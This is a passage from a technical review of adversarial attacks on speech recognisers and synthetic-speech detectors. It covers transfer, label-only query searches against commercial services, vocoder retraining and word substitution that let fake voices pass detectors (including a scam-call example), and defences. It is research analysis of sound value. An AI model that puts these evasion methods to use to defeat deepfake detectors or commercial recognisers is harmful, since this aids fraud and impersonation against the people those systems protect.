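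The difference does not seem to be due to accuracy. The networks without pretraining were less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11%, but a pretrained model fine-tuned on ten hours of speech also had an error rate of 11%, and examples from larger, separately pretrained models scored 43% on it. The surrogate's accuracy mattered more than the target's. Examples made on the ten-hour model scored at most 13% on the larger ones.

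Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. Transcription needs only some of the information in speech, and two models can rely on different parts of it. Pretraining to predict the recording itself requires much more of that information, so separately trained models should overlap more. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure the overlap. Comparing the gradients of two recognisers on the same recordings would estimate ρ directly and show whether pretraining raises it.

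The search method also affected how well perturbations transferred. Olivier and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the surrogate at each step, so the perturbation had to work on many slightly different networks. In the example they plotted, the search without dropout converged much faster on the surrogate, but the resulting perturbation performed much worse on the other models. Randomly varying the room during the search serves the same purpose when a perturbation is meant for playback.

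### Are recognisers' boundaries irregular?

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, argue that transfer fails because the decision boundaries of speech recognisers are "irregular and unstable", and less smooth than those of image classifiers. They based this on attacks in which some phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, were harder to turn into the target than others, in a pattern that varied between models. They illustrated the idea with a drawing of a wavy boundary but did not measure distance or curvature.

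Perfectly flat boundaries could produce the same pattern. One model's boundary might be close for "n" and distant for "d", while another model's might be the reverse. A targeted phrase would then often fail to transfer because at least one phoneme had not crossed the second model's boundary.

The study's most erratic result came when Guo and colleagues added random noise while searching for a perturbation. They made 20 examples at each noise level and tried them on three commercial recognisers, giving 60 trials per level. The number of successes was 5 without noise, 27 with noise of up to 4,000 on the waveform's integer scale, 0 at 12,500, 35 at 20,000 and 3 at 25,000. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large swings. But each noise level led the search to a different perturbation, so the numbers don't trace the boundary along any one direction. At 20,000, the noise also completely covered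 the music that carried the phrase.

Guo and colleagues then combined three surrogates, DeepSpeech, Lingvo and Kaldi (an older open-source toolkit), to find perturbations that lay beyond several decision boundaries at once. One method followed the gradient of a randomly chosen surrogate at each step and succeeded in 41 of 60 trials. The other averaged the gradients, giving less weight to large ones, and succeeded in 35. Both rates are high compared with the 4% to 22% they report for earlier attacks made on a single model. However, dropout on Kaldi alone had succeeded in 36 of 60 trials for one phrase, so the benefit of combining models is uncertain. In the Kaldi test they also checked intermediate versions of each example against the services throughout the search and counted the example if any version worked, which is easier than transferring one finished example.

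The claim that recognisers have irregular boundaries is therefore a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring the boundary between two specified transcripts, using methods like those Paiton and colleagues applied to image classifiers. Until then, differences in direction and the number of conditions a sentence imposes are enough to explain why transfer usually fails.

### Fine-tuned versions of a public model

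Organisations often fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new version private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations made on the public model still work on the private one. Their attacker never queries the private model and only wants it to make mistakes.

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice. They kept the perturbation at least 27 dB below the speech, which limited it to about 1/500 of the speech's energy. Automatic quality measures suggest that the speech remains highly intelligible, with a faint hiss in the pauses, but they did not test this with listeners. The word error rates below are averages over the three languages. The last column is for models trained with the defence the paper is named after.

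| Model | Fine-tuned, no attack | Public model, attacked | Fine-tuned, same attack | With the defence, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 16% | 143% | 93% | 27% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 16% | 148% | 83% | 26% |
| wav2vec 2.0, multilingual | 18% | 115% | 100% | 31% |
| MMS-1B, multilingual | 16% | 137% | 93% | 26% |

Across all four models, the attack raised the fine-tuned versions' error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Whisper often produced fluent but unrelated sentences. In one case, it turned a Portuguese sentence about a late train into a subtitle credit thanking the viewer for watching. The wav2vec 2.0 and MMS models, which use CTC, mostly got individual words wrong or broke them into fragments.

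Most of the damage comes from the perturbation's direction rather than its loudness. Babble noise mixed in 15 dB below the speech was 12 dB louder than the attack, but it raised the error rates of three fine-tuned Polish models by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. As the training data grew from 30 to 1,000 hours, the error rate on clean recordings fell steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and remained at about 82%. Training on ordinary recordings apparently does little to move the model's decision boundary in the directions that the attack uses. Abdullah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that, for this reason, fine-tuned models might be an exception to their negative results.

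The defence trains the model on perturbations made on the unchanged public model and on others made using both models' gradients. It also penalises the new encoder if its output for a perturbed recording is far from the public encoder's output for the clean one. This reduced the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 16.4% to 18.9%.

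An attacker who knows the defence can use it to train a better surrogate. In Polish and Portuguese tests on Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0, perturbations made on the public model gave the defended private models error rates of 22–33%. Perturbations from a surrogate trained with the same defence on other recordings raised the rates to 41–49%. When the surrogate was trained on the same recordings as the private model and differed only in its seed, the rates rose to 45–53%. With full access to the private model, the attacker reached 55–61%.

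A new seed therefore lowered this attacker's results by only 8 to 9 points, although no whole phrase had transferred between copies of DeepSpeech trained from different seeds. One likely reason is that the surrogate and the private model both started from the same public weights, whereas each copy of DeepSpeech was trained from scratch. Another is that the attack only had to cause errors. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted sentences.

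### What survives an update

Quiet adversarial examples that target a whole sentence will probably stop working if the recogniser is retrained from scratch, even with the same data and design. Retraining is less reliable against examples that add a single word, which transferred between Conformers 18% of the time. It is harder to predict whether loud examples will transfer. Chen and colleagues took examples for five phrases from DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and tested them on two later versions. One phrase almost always worked on both, two sometimes did and two never did.

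Adversarial examples transfer much better between recognisers that differ only in fine-tuning than between recognisers that were pretrained separately. Olivier and colleagues compared recognisers that shared a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder but were fine-tuned on either 100 or 960 hours of speech. Examples made on one still produced about half of the target words on the other. Examples made on the 960-hour version produced only 11% of the target words on a larger wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on the same recordings, and none on one pretrained on a larger collection. An update that keeps the encoder may therefore spoil the attacker's exact sentence but leave the recording just as hard to transcribe correctly.

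How far a perturbation pushes a recording past the decision boundary probably matters as well. Changing only the number format, a far smaller change than 1,000 hours of fine-tuning, stopped many of Pizarro and colleagues' minimal-distortion examples from working. Nafez and colleagues' attack instead kept increasing the model's loss within its 27 dB limit, which can push a recording well past the first boundary it crosses. A developer who wants to know whether an update has removed a weakness would need to test the updated recogniser with perturbations like Nafez and colleagues', made on the public model it is based on.

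## Searching for the boundary of commercial recognisers by queries

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can still send recordings to a recogniser and examine the output. Many commercial services return only a final transcript, with no confidence score, so the attacker gets one yes-or-no answer from each query, such as whether the transcript matches the target. With enough answers, the attacker can work out where the decision boundary lies near a particular recording.

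### From labels to a position and a direction

Suppose the answer is "no" for a recording x and "yes" for another recording x′. The answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them. A binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends give different answers, and repeats. Ten queries locate a change to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

A shorter perturbation usually lies in some other direction. HopSkipJump, the label-only attack mentioned earlier, looks for it by estimating the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. As Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) explain in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the attack starts from a point on the boundary and takes B small steps of length δ in random directions u_b. It sets a_b to +1 if the answer after a step is "yes" and to −1 if it is "no". The average

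(1/B) Σ_b a_b u_b

then points roughly towards the "yes" side. The attack moves in that direction and runs another binary search back towards the original recording, which usually ends at a closer boundary point.

The estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions d grows. For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the average and the true normal is about

1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

For one second of audio with 16,000 samples, 100 queries give a cosine of 0.06 and 1,000 give 0.20. Reaching 0.5 takes about 8,400 queries, compared with 1,600 for a CIFAR-10 image. The binary search needs far fewer, about 21 for the same second of audio by Chen and colleagues' rule for its precision.

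Curvature also adds to the cost. Chen and colleagues prove that, leaving aside sampling error, the cosine is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇F‖²),

where F is the score difference and L limits how quickly its gradient changes. A strongly curved boundary has a large L relative to the gradient, so δ has to be small. But small steps from a point slightly off the boundary nearly all land on the same side and reveal very little. An answer carries one bit of information when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and about 0.01 bits when one of them turns up once in a thousand queries.

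Some attacks get more information from each answer. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary along either. If a perturbation of a given length changes the label in one direction but not the other, the first direction is better.

Restricting the search to a random subspace doesn't help the attacker. With 100 queries in a subspace spanned by 160 random noise patterns, the attacker's estimate has a cosine of 0.53 with the best direction in that subspace. That direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the true normal, so the overall cosine is 0.05, slightly worse than the 0.06 from searching the full space. A restricted search helps only if it uses sounds that are more likely than random noise to affect the output, such as fragments of speech.

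### What additional queries buy

Researchers measure these attacks by the number of queries they require because the attacker needs little computation, while services charge for audio, limit the rate of requests and may detect thousands of similar recordings. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's speech service.

A query count means little without the size of the resulting perturbation. HopSkipJump starts from an input that already has the wrong label, such as an image covered in noise or a photograph of the target class. It has therefore crossed the boundary before the main search begins, and the remaining queries bring the example closer to the original. Chen and colleagues report these median Euclidean lengths for two residual networks:

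| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The distance of 0.13 is close to the little over 0.1 that Paiton and colleagues measured with gradients on another residual network. Evidently, labels alone can locate a nearby boundary well, given enough queries. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the method. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), eight methods limited to 1,000 queries had success rates on images ranging from 24% to 79%.

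*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of search to speech. Its attack, Occam, starts from synthetic speech that the service already transcribes as the target command and moves it towards a harmless recording. It splits the waveform into groups of samples and searches one group at a time, because searching all the samples together works poorly.

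Occam and three general boundary searches, including HopSkipJump, all succeeded in ten out of ten trials on five commercial services. These success rates are little help in judging the methods, because each search begins inside the target region and never accepts a step out of it. Occam's perturbations were quieter, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB after 30,000 queries (10,000 on Google's service), compared with 6 to 9 dB for the other three. They still had about a fifth of the recording's amplitude.

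Untargeted attacks took far fewer queries. With 200 queries, Occam changed the output of all five services every time, at ratios of 29 to 40 dB.

A test on a detector of synthetic audio also showed that crossing a decision boundary is easier than finding a small perturbation that crosses it. In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump against their own detector. With 100 queries, the attack almost always reached the target class, but only 0.13% of the results were valid adversarial examples. With 5,000 queries, 9.75% were valid, mainly because the extra queries had reduced the distortion.

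### When the recogniser returns nothing

In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary boundary searches fail on speech recognisers. When they merged photographs of a cat and a dog, Google's image service labelled the result a cat with 89% confidence. But when they mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward", Google's speech service returned no transcript. They conclude that a recogniser's decision boundary is "non-contiguous", meaning that each command has its own boundary and the recogniser rejects any sound that falls between them.

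The missing transcript can be treated as one more output, whose region has ordinary boundaries with the regions around it, like the "silence" region of Vadillo and Santana's command classifier. For example, a service might return a transcript only when its confidence s(x) reaches a threshold τ. The region without transcripts then ends where s(x) − τ = 0, the same kind of boundary as in speaker verification. Google's service may use a different rule, but any rule that gives each sound either a transcript or nothing divides the space into regions with and without transcripts.

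Binary search between the recordings of "stop" and "backward" still works, because each query can check whether the transcript is "backward". The answer is "no" for the first recording and "yes" for the second, and an empty transcript counts as "no". Occam, which worked on Google's service, relies on this kind of question.

An empty transcript removes information about an attack's progress. If the attack counts how many letters match the target, the count is the same throughout the empty region and gives no direction for the search. The starting point therefore matters. Guo and colleagues ran a general boundary search from random noise on two versions of DeepSpeech, and it never finished because the noise kept producing empty transcripts. When Zheng and colleagues started their searches from synthetic target speech, DeepSpeech output the target every time. They also count any change in the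 output as an untargeted success, which would include an empty transcript.

One mixture of two words on one service is also weak evidence about the whole space, because it tests a single point on a single line, and the "stop" and "backward" regions could still touch elsewhere. Not all recognisers reject unclear audio, either. Guo and colleagues later found that Google's service was the most likely of four to do so, while Amazon's always returned a transcript.

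Their own example of a successful search also fits poorly with the idea that the regions are isolated. As they added short pieces of speech to "stop", the transcript became "stopwhat", "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". The recogniser didn't reject the recording at any of the steps they list. This doesn't prove that the regions touch, because each added piece could have carried the recording over a narrow gap.

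There is better evidence that some regions without transcripts lie close to speech. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech return no transcript by adding very quiet perturbations to speech, and *Whispering Under the Eaves* reports that commercial services returned an empty result or "NA" for a few adversarial recordings. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the space between recordings of different words these regions occupy. Researchers could measure this on an open recogniser by mixing many pairs of words in closely spaced proportions and noting the proportions at which the transcript disappears.

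### The cost of PhantomSound

PhantomSound adds fragments of speech about as long as a phoneme, then uses estimates of the boundary's direction to make them quieter. Guo and colleagues report these average numbers of queries per adversarial example:

| Service | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 345 | 1,997 |
| Microsoft | 251 | 1,232 |
| Amazon | 215 | 1,229 |
| IBM | 314 | 1,548 |

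The headline figures of about 300 queries for an untargeted attack and 1,500 for a targeted one come from these results. The targeted averages cover only four pairs of commands. On the Google and IBM services, the attack failed every time on one of the four targets, and the averages exclude those failures. Guo and colleagues report an overall success rate of 68% for targeted attacks, so the expected number of queries per success is higher than 1,500.

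Guo and colleagues also say that PhantomSound reduces the cost of an untargeted attack by 93.1% and of a targeted attack by 65.5%. These figures compare the price of the audio sent to the service, not the number of queries. The baseline is Devil's Whisper, an earlier attack that trains a substitute model on a service's answers. Building the substitute takes 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each, which they spread over ten commands, and each example takes about 100 more queries of six seconds. That comes to 72.5 minutes of audio per example, compared with 5 minutes for an untargeted PhantomSound attack and 25 for a targeted one.

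By the same calculation, Devil's Whisper uses 150 + 100 = 250 queries per example. PhantomSound uses slightly more for an untargeted attack and six times as many for a targeted one. It is still cheaper because its recordings last only about a second, but the saving would shrink on a service that bills each request for a minimum length of audio.

Guo and colleagues also claim a 95% reduction in queries compared with Occam, from about 30,000 to 1,500. But Zheng and colleagues chose the 30,000 as a budget for making the perturbation quieter, and Occam had reached its target from the start. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give Occam's query count as about 10,000. The tasks also differ. Occam disguises a command as an unrelated recording, while PhantomSound's targets often change one word, such as "turn right"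 to "turn left". A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same recordings and targets and plot the perturbation's loudness against the number of queries. For untargeted attacks, the two use similar numbers of queries, 200 for Occam and 300 for PhantomSound.

The best evidence that speech fragments help comes from tests on DeepSpeech and its successor. For ten commands at equal distortion, PhantomSound needed 185 queries on DeepSpeech and 226 on its successor. An attack that uses the model's scores needed 206 and 197, and a white-box attack needed 90 and 75. Starting from speech-like sounds seems to make up for much of the information missing from labels, although ten commands are a small sample.

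PhantomSound's perturbations are not especially small. Based on two volunteers, Guo and colleagues treat a distortion of 10 as unnoticeable, where distortion is the sum of the squared changes. Over one second, a distortion of 10 is about −32 dB relative to full scale. Vadillo and Santana limited their universal perturbations for spoken commands to about −62 dB on the same scale. In a separate test with 20 volunteers, most heard the perturbation at short range, but fewer than half thought it sounded abnormal.

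### Query counts since 2023

Cheng and colleagues report a much lower count in *ALIF*, an average of 35 queries per example on commercial recognisers. They change the internal features of a speech synthesiser, so each query tests a sound that already contains much of the target phrase. Because this produces garbled speech rather than a small change to an existing recording, the count does not measure how many queries it takes to find a nearby boundary.

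No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a comparable query count for a commercial recogniser that returns only transcripts. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) uses only transcripts, but it tests the smallest version of Whisper on a local computer and limits the search by time. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that an older attack on speaker recognition needs about 11,500 to 14,200 queries, but that attack uses similarity scores. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does not query the target. PhantomSound's figures describe services as they were in 2023, and later updates may have moved the boundaries or changed how often the services reject unclear audio.

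A service could also make long searches harder by looking for sequences of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that recognised attacks on image classifiers after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. If a detector for speech worked as quickly, it would stop a typical PhantomSound search well before 300 queries, though an attacker might spread the queries over several accounts.

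## Changing the voice or the words instead of adding noise

Changing a sound's pitch or start time alters only one number in a description of how the sound was made, but it can put the new waveform far from the original, as with the delayed 500 Hz tone in the first section. If the pitch of a steady 200 Hz tone rises by 1%, about a sixth of a semitone, the new tone drifts in and out of step with the old one. Over a full second, the difference between them has √2 times the Euclidean length of the original, which is as far away as an unrelated sound of the same loudness would be. Starting a recording a tenth of a second later has a similar effect, because speech samples that far apart usually have little in common.

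Let p be a list of such numbers, such as pitch and speaking rate, and let g(p) be the waveform they produce. If w is the gradient of the score difference F at x = g(p), and the matrix J holds the rate at which each sample changes with each number, the boundary distance measured in p is about

|F(x)| / ‖Jᵀw‖₂,

as long as F changes roughly linearly with p. This distance depends on how strongly the model reacts to the voice, and it has no fixed relation to the distance in the waveform. In the invented linear classifier, a recording with a typical sample value of 0.1 has a length of 12.6, so the 1% pitch change moves it by 17.9, or 57 times the boundary distance. If the direction of that move has nothing to do with the weights, it typically changes F by only 0.18, less than half of what is needed. The best waveform perturbation is far smaller, but an attacker may not be able to produce it with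 any setting of pitch or speaking rate.

### Altering features and rebuilding the speech

The vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters the features that WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, computes for each short frame of a clean recording. The change has a norm of at most 10% of the features' norm, and a vocoder converts the altered features back into a waveform. The search is untargeted and adjusts the features to make the correct transcript less likely under a surrogate model, the small version of Whisper. It includes penalties for features that jitter from frame to frame and for extra high-frequency energy.

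The paper tests the resulting speech on Whisper-small with eight defences. Four are forms of adversarial training. The other four process the input: a low-pass filter, WaveGuard, which transforms the audio, AudioPure, which tries to remove perturbations with a generative model, and a vote based on Pizarro and colleagues' changes of number format. These are the word error rates on English audiobook recordings:

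| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Number-format vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 61% | 8–10% | 16% | 15% | 8% | 46% |
| Gradient steps designed to transfer | 79% | 30–39% | 42% | 55% | 42% | 78% |
| Silencing segment | over 99% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 80% |
| Changed features and vocoder | 75% | 67–71% | 68% | 57% | 71% | 79% |

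Without a defence, two of the waveform attacks did more damage than the vocoder attack. The vocoder attack was stronger only against defences, and the best waveform attack came close to it against WaveGuard and the vote. Against adversarial training, the vocoder attack caused an average error rate 36 percentage points higher than the best waveform attack did.

All the attacks used gradients from the undefended Whisper-small, so the low error rates for waveform attacks on the defended models measure how well perturbations transfer. An attacker with the defended models' own gradients might find much more effective perturbations. The table gives stronger evidence that adversarial training on waveform perturbations protects poorly against resynthesised speech. One likely reason is that a vocoder doesn't have to reproduce the original waveform sample by sample, so its output can lie far outside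 the small region around each recording that the training covered.

The same altered speech transferred to other undefended recognisers. The word error rate was 53% on the large version of Whisper, 40% on a recogniser built on HuBERT and 42% on one built on wav2vec 2.0. In a separate test on Mandarin, adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small got 65% to 67% of characters wrong.

Resynthesising speech with the vocoder does little harm by itself. When the researchers removed the part of the search that pushes Whisper towards errors, the word error rate was only 6.6%. Removing the two penalties lowered both the error rate and the sound quality. The lower error rate is surprising, because penalties normally restrict an attack, and reducing their weight had raised the error rate slightly. The researchers suggest that the penalties guide the search towards changes that the vocoder can turn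 into natural speech.

The researchers state in the paper's appendix that matching these attacks exactly by norm is not meaningful, because one adds noise, another adds a sound before the speech and a third resynthesises the speech. They instead used the strongest setting of each attack that kept three automatic quality scores above 2.5 on a five-point scale. The vocoder attack scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59, close to the 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76 for clean speech. The best waveform attack scored lower, at 2.76, 2.52 and 2.53, and was also less effective against adversarial training.

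Ten volunteers heard no difference between the clean and altered versions in 86% of pairs. When they transcribed the altered speech, their word error rate was 5.5%. The transcription test is the most important check, because changing speech features could turn one word into another for people as well as for the recogniser. There is no matching figure for the clean recordings, but with an error rate of 5.5%, few words can have changed for listeners.

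The 78% word error rate after playback, mentioned earlier, comes from a test in which the researchers used smartphones to re-record 100 sentences from three speakers. Playback seems to have weakened the attack very little, although the attack's search didn't simulate room acoustics. But the researchers didn't play a waveform attack for comparison, so the test doesn't show that feature changes withstand playback in a room better than added noise does.

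Attackers can also change a sound's internal description in a neural codec, which compresses sound into a short series of numbers and then rebuilds it. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) found in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that changes to this description survived compression far better than waveform changes with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Altering codec descriptions instead of waveforms doesn't always give the attacker an advantage. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) trained a network to alter codec descriptions in a single step. Their targeted attack on speaker verification succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 83% for Carlini and Wagner's method on waveforms. On spoken commands, it reached the chosen word 78% of the time, compared with 94% for a network that altered waveforms. The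 paper reports no distortion figures, so the higher success rates could come from larger changes rather than a closer boundary.

### Noise and synthetic speech detectors

One way to try to push fake speech across a detector's boundary is to alter the waveform directly. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) did this to RawNet2, a detector that takes raw samples as input. They ran repeated gradient steps on 2,800 clips without changing any sample by more than 0.005 of full scale, or −46 dB. The detector's accuracy fell to 0.7%, from 95% on the full test set.

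The 95% accuracy overstates how well the detector worked. Fakes make up 96% of that test set, so labelling every clip fake would have been slightly more accurate. The detector's equal error rate was 22%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real clips. Still, an accuracy of 0.7% means almost every clip had a decision boundary within the limit. The perturbations follow the gradient, so they are not random, although Warren and his co-authors describe them as small amounts of white noise.

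Warren and colleagues' own detector uses six measurements of pitch and voice quality, including how much the timing and strength of vocal-cord vibrations vary from one cycle to the next. The clips that fooled RawNet2 barely affected the detector's accuracy, and in the example they plotted, the perturbation left the pitch unchanged. They conclude that gradient attacks cannot defeat their detector because its pitch measurement provides no gradient to follow.

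That conclusion is about how an attacker finds a perturbation, not how far away the boundary is. An attacker could use a label-only search such as HopSkipJump, which doesn't need gradients, or alter the pitch itself, but Warren and his co-authors tried neither. Their results show that a clip can be very close to one detector's boundary while the same noise barely moves it towards another's. A small change in the voice might have the opposite effect.

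### Changing the synthesiser

An attacker who makes the fake speech can change the synthesiser instead of its recordings. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) continued training a vocoder with an added penalty whenever RawNet2 classified its output as fake. Once trained, the vocoder needs no further search and adds no separate noise. Its changed parameters affect everything it produces, somewhat like a universal perturbation, but the effect differs between recordings.

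RawNet2's equal error rate rose from 5.8% to 39%. The rates of two detectors not used in the training also rose, from 3.4% to 38% for TSSD and from 0.85% to 21% for AASIST. Training against both RawNet2 and TSSD raised their rates to 44% and 43%, but AASIST's only to 23%.

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, offer a possible explanation for why such changes transfer. They argue that ordinary attacks on detectors of synthetic singing tend to cross the surrogate's boundary without removing the traces of synthesis that other detectors look for. A retrained vocoder could remove some of these traces. In line with this, Cui and colleagues found that the new vocoder's output was statistically closer to real speech and that listeners preferred its quality. Some of the errors may therefore come from better synthesis rather than a weakness in the detectors' boundaries.

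The detectors had also learned to recognize fake speech from the original vocoder's output. Continued training might have changed that output enough to confuse them even without the penalty. Giving the original vocoder the same amount of extra training, but no feedback from a detector, would show how much of the increase comes from the extra training alone.

### Changing only the transcript

In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) kept the same synthesiser and voice but changed the words. As a first test, they replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 sentences. Up to 5.7% of the new clips fooled AASIST-2, an open-source detector. They then used detectors' scores to choose which words to replace. They accepted a substitute only if it was the same part of speech and, according to a language model, kept the sentence's meaning similar.

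The researchers tested three open-source detectors with nine synthetic voices. In nine of the 27 detector-voice combinations, the search made more than 60% of the correctly detected clips pass as real. Success rates varied widely by voice. Against AASIST-2, the rate was 82% for a clone of one celebrity's voice and 20% for a clone of another's. Against RawNet2, it was below 22% for seven of the nine voices but reached 76% for one.

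Three studies have now attacked RawNet2 in different ways, though each used a separately trained version:

| What the attacker changed | Information used | Effect on RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, by at most 0.005 of full scale | Gradients | Accuracy fell to 0.7% |
| Vocoder parameters | Gradients | Equal error rate rose from 5.8% to 39% |
| Words in the transcript | Detector's scores | 0% to 76% of detected fakes passed as real |

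Nguyen and his co-authors also tested two commercial detectors, which they call API-A and API-B, on 100 sentences for each synthesiser:

| Detector | Synthesiser | Fakes detected, original words | Fakes detected, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-A | OpenAI | 95% | 32% |
| API-A | F5 | 99% | 70% |
| API-A | Kokoro | 100% | 74% |
| API-A | Coqui | 100% | 98% |
| API-B | OpenAI | 100% | 96% |
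| API-B | F5, Kokoro and Coqui | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 100% to 32%, but the detailed results give 95% as the starting point. API-B's results hardly changed, partly because it labeled most recordings fake. On a separate dataset, it wrongly flagged 72% of real recordings, compared with 37% for API-A. Moving the boundary deep into real speech makes it harder for a fake to cross, but the resulting false alarms would make the detector useless for many purposes.

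### Why new words are not a small step

Replacing one word in a sentence changes the sound a synthesiser produces for that word, and may also change the rhythm, pitch and timing of everything after it. The new waveform may be very far from the old one, so recordings of two sentences that differ by one synonym can fall on opposite sides of a detector's boundary even when neither is close to it.

A search over words also gives the attacker many attempts. If each new version had an independent 5.7% chance of passing as real, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of 20 versions passed. Real attempts aren't independent, and some sentences are harder than others, but ordinary variation between recordings could produce much of the reported success. Comparing the results with those from the same number of random sentences in the same voice would show how much the choice of synonyms adds.

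Nguyen and his co-authors analysed which properties of altered clips were associated with fooling the open-source detectors. Clips were more likely to pass as real when their spectrograms differed more from the original's, which suggests that large acoustic changes help. Clips with fewer changed words were also more likely to pass, but this could be because the search stops early on easy sentences and keeps replacing words in difficult ones.

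The most useful predictor for understanding the boundary was how tightly a detector's internal representations of clips in one voice clustered. Changing the words almost never fooled the detector when these representations were nearly identical, but it did so much more often when they were more spread out. The transcript results are therefore good evidence that the speech a synthesiser can produce in one voice may extend across the boundary, though they don't measure how far any particular clip is from it.

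The role of language is less clear. Nguyen and his co-authors found that fake clips were more likely to pass as real after their sentences were made less predictable. They suggest that the detectors picked up a bias from a common training set, where the fake and real clips have different kinds of sentences. But the fake clips in that set have the less predictable sentences, so a simple bias should have made the detectors more likely to label the altered clips as fake.

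The replacements can also seem like bigger changes to a listener than the similarity scores imply. In a simulated scam call, the search replaced "immediately" with "succinctly" and "kidney cancer" with "liver cancer". API-A's estimated probability that the caller was real rose from below 1% to between 58% and 90%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the new wording would make people suspicious.

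### Words and sounds in reasoning detectors

*SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) tested both kinds of change on five audio language models that explain their reasoning before labelling a clip real or fake. The sound changes included noise, echoes, fades and changes in volume or timing. Changing the words succeeded 62% of the time on average, and changing the sound 47%. These figures don't show that the boundary is closer when the words change, because the word changes came from a search, the sound changes were random, and the two tests used different clips.

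The researchers also tested changes in timing. They stretched or compressed clips by 5% or 10%, or shifted them by up to two seconds and moved the part that ran off the end back to the start. These changes made the models mislabel about a third to a half of the clips they had labelled correctly, even though the researchers did not search for a harmful direction. The shifts can leave an audible join, so they can be more noticeable than a simple delay.

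Whether changing the words or changing the sound succeeded more often on average also depended on how the researchers had trained the models to reason. When a different model generated the training explanations, changing the words succeeded on 4%, 12% and 16% of clips for three of the four models, while changing the sound succeeded on 43%, 53% and 49%. For the fourth model, Gemma, changing the words still succeeded more often, at 93% compared with 86%.

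## Speech models trained or randomised to keep the boundary farther away

Developers can try to move a speech model's decision boundary farther from ordinary recordings, so that an attacker needs a larger perturbation. They can train the model on adversarial examples, add random noise inside it, or remove sound that people do not hear or need. With a related method, randomised smoothing, they can also prove that the boundary is at least a certain distance away.

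### Training on the worst perturbations

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of recording x, L is the loss, and the maximum covers every perturbation δ that changes no sample by more than ε. For a linear classifier, the worst such δ lowers the score difference F(x) by ε‖w‖₁. The classifier still gets the recording right only if F(x)/‖w‖₁ is larger than ε, and that ratio is the boundary distance under the maximum norm. The training therefore tries to keep the boundary at least ε away from each recording.

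For a deep network, developers approximate the worst perturbation by running a gradient attack on every training recording. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. This added computation is a bigger obstacle for speech recognisers than for classifiers, because strong attacks on recognisers take much longer to compute (Olivier and Raj, 2021, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*).

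### Three networks built on a model of the ear

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, compared adversarial training with internal noise. Their networks identify which of 793 words a speaker says in the middle of a two-second clip. The waveform first passes through 211 filters modelled on the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. A ResNet-50 then classifies the resulting cochleagram, which shows how the energy in each frequency band changes over time.

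The standard version had no defence. The adversarially trained version used perturbations that changed each sample by at most 0.001. All clips had a typical sample value of 0.1, so these perturbations were at least 40 dB weaker than the sound. The noisy version added new Gaussian noise to the cochleagram each time it processed a clip, during both training and testing.

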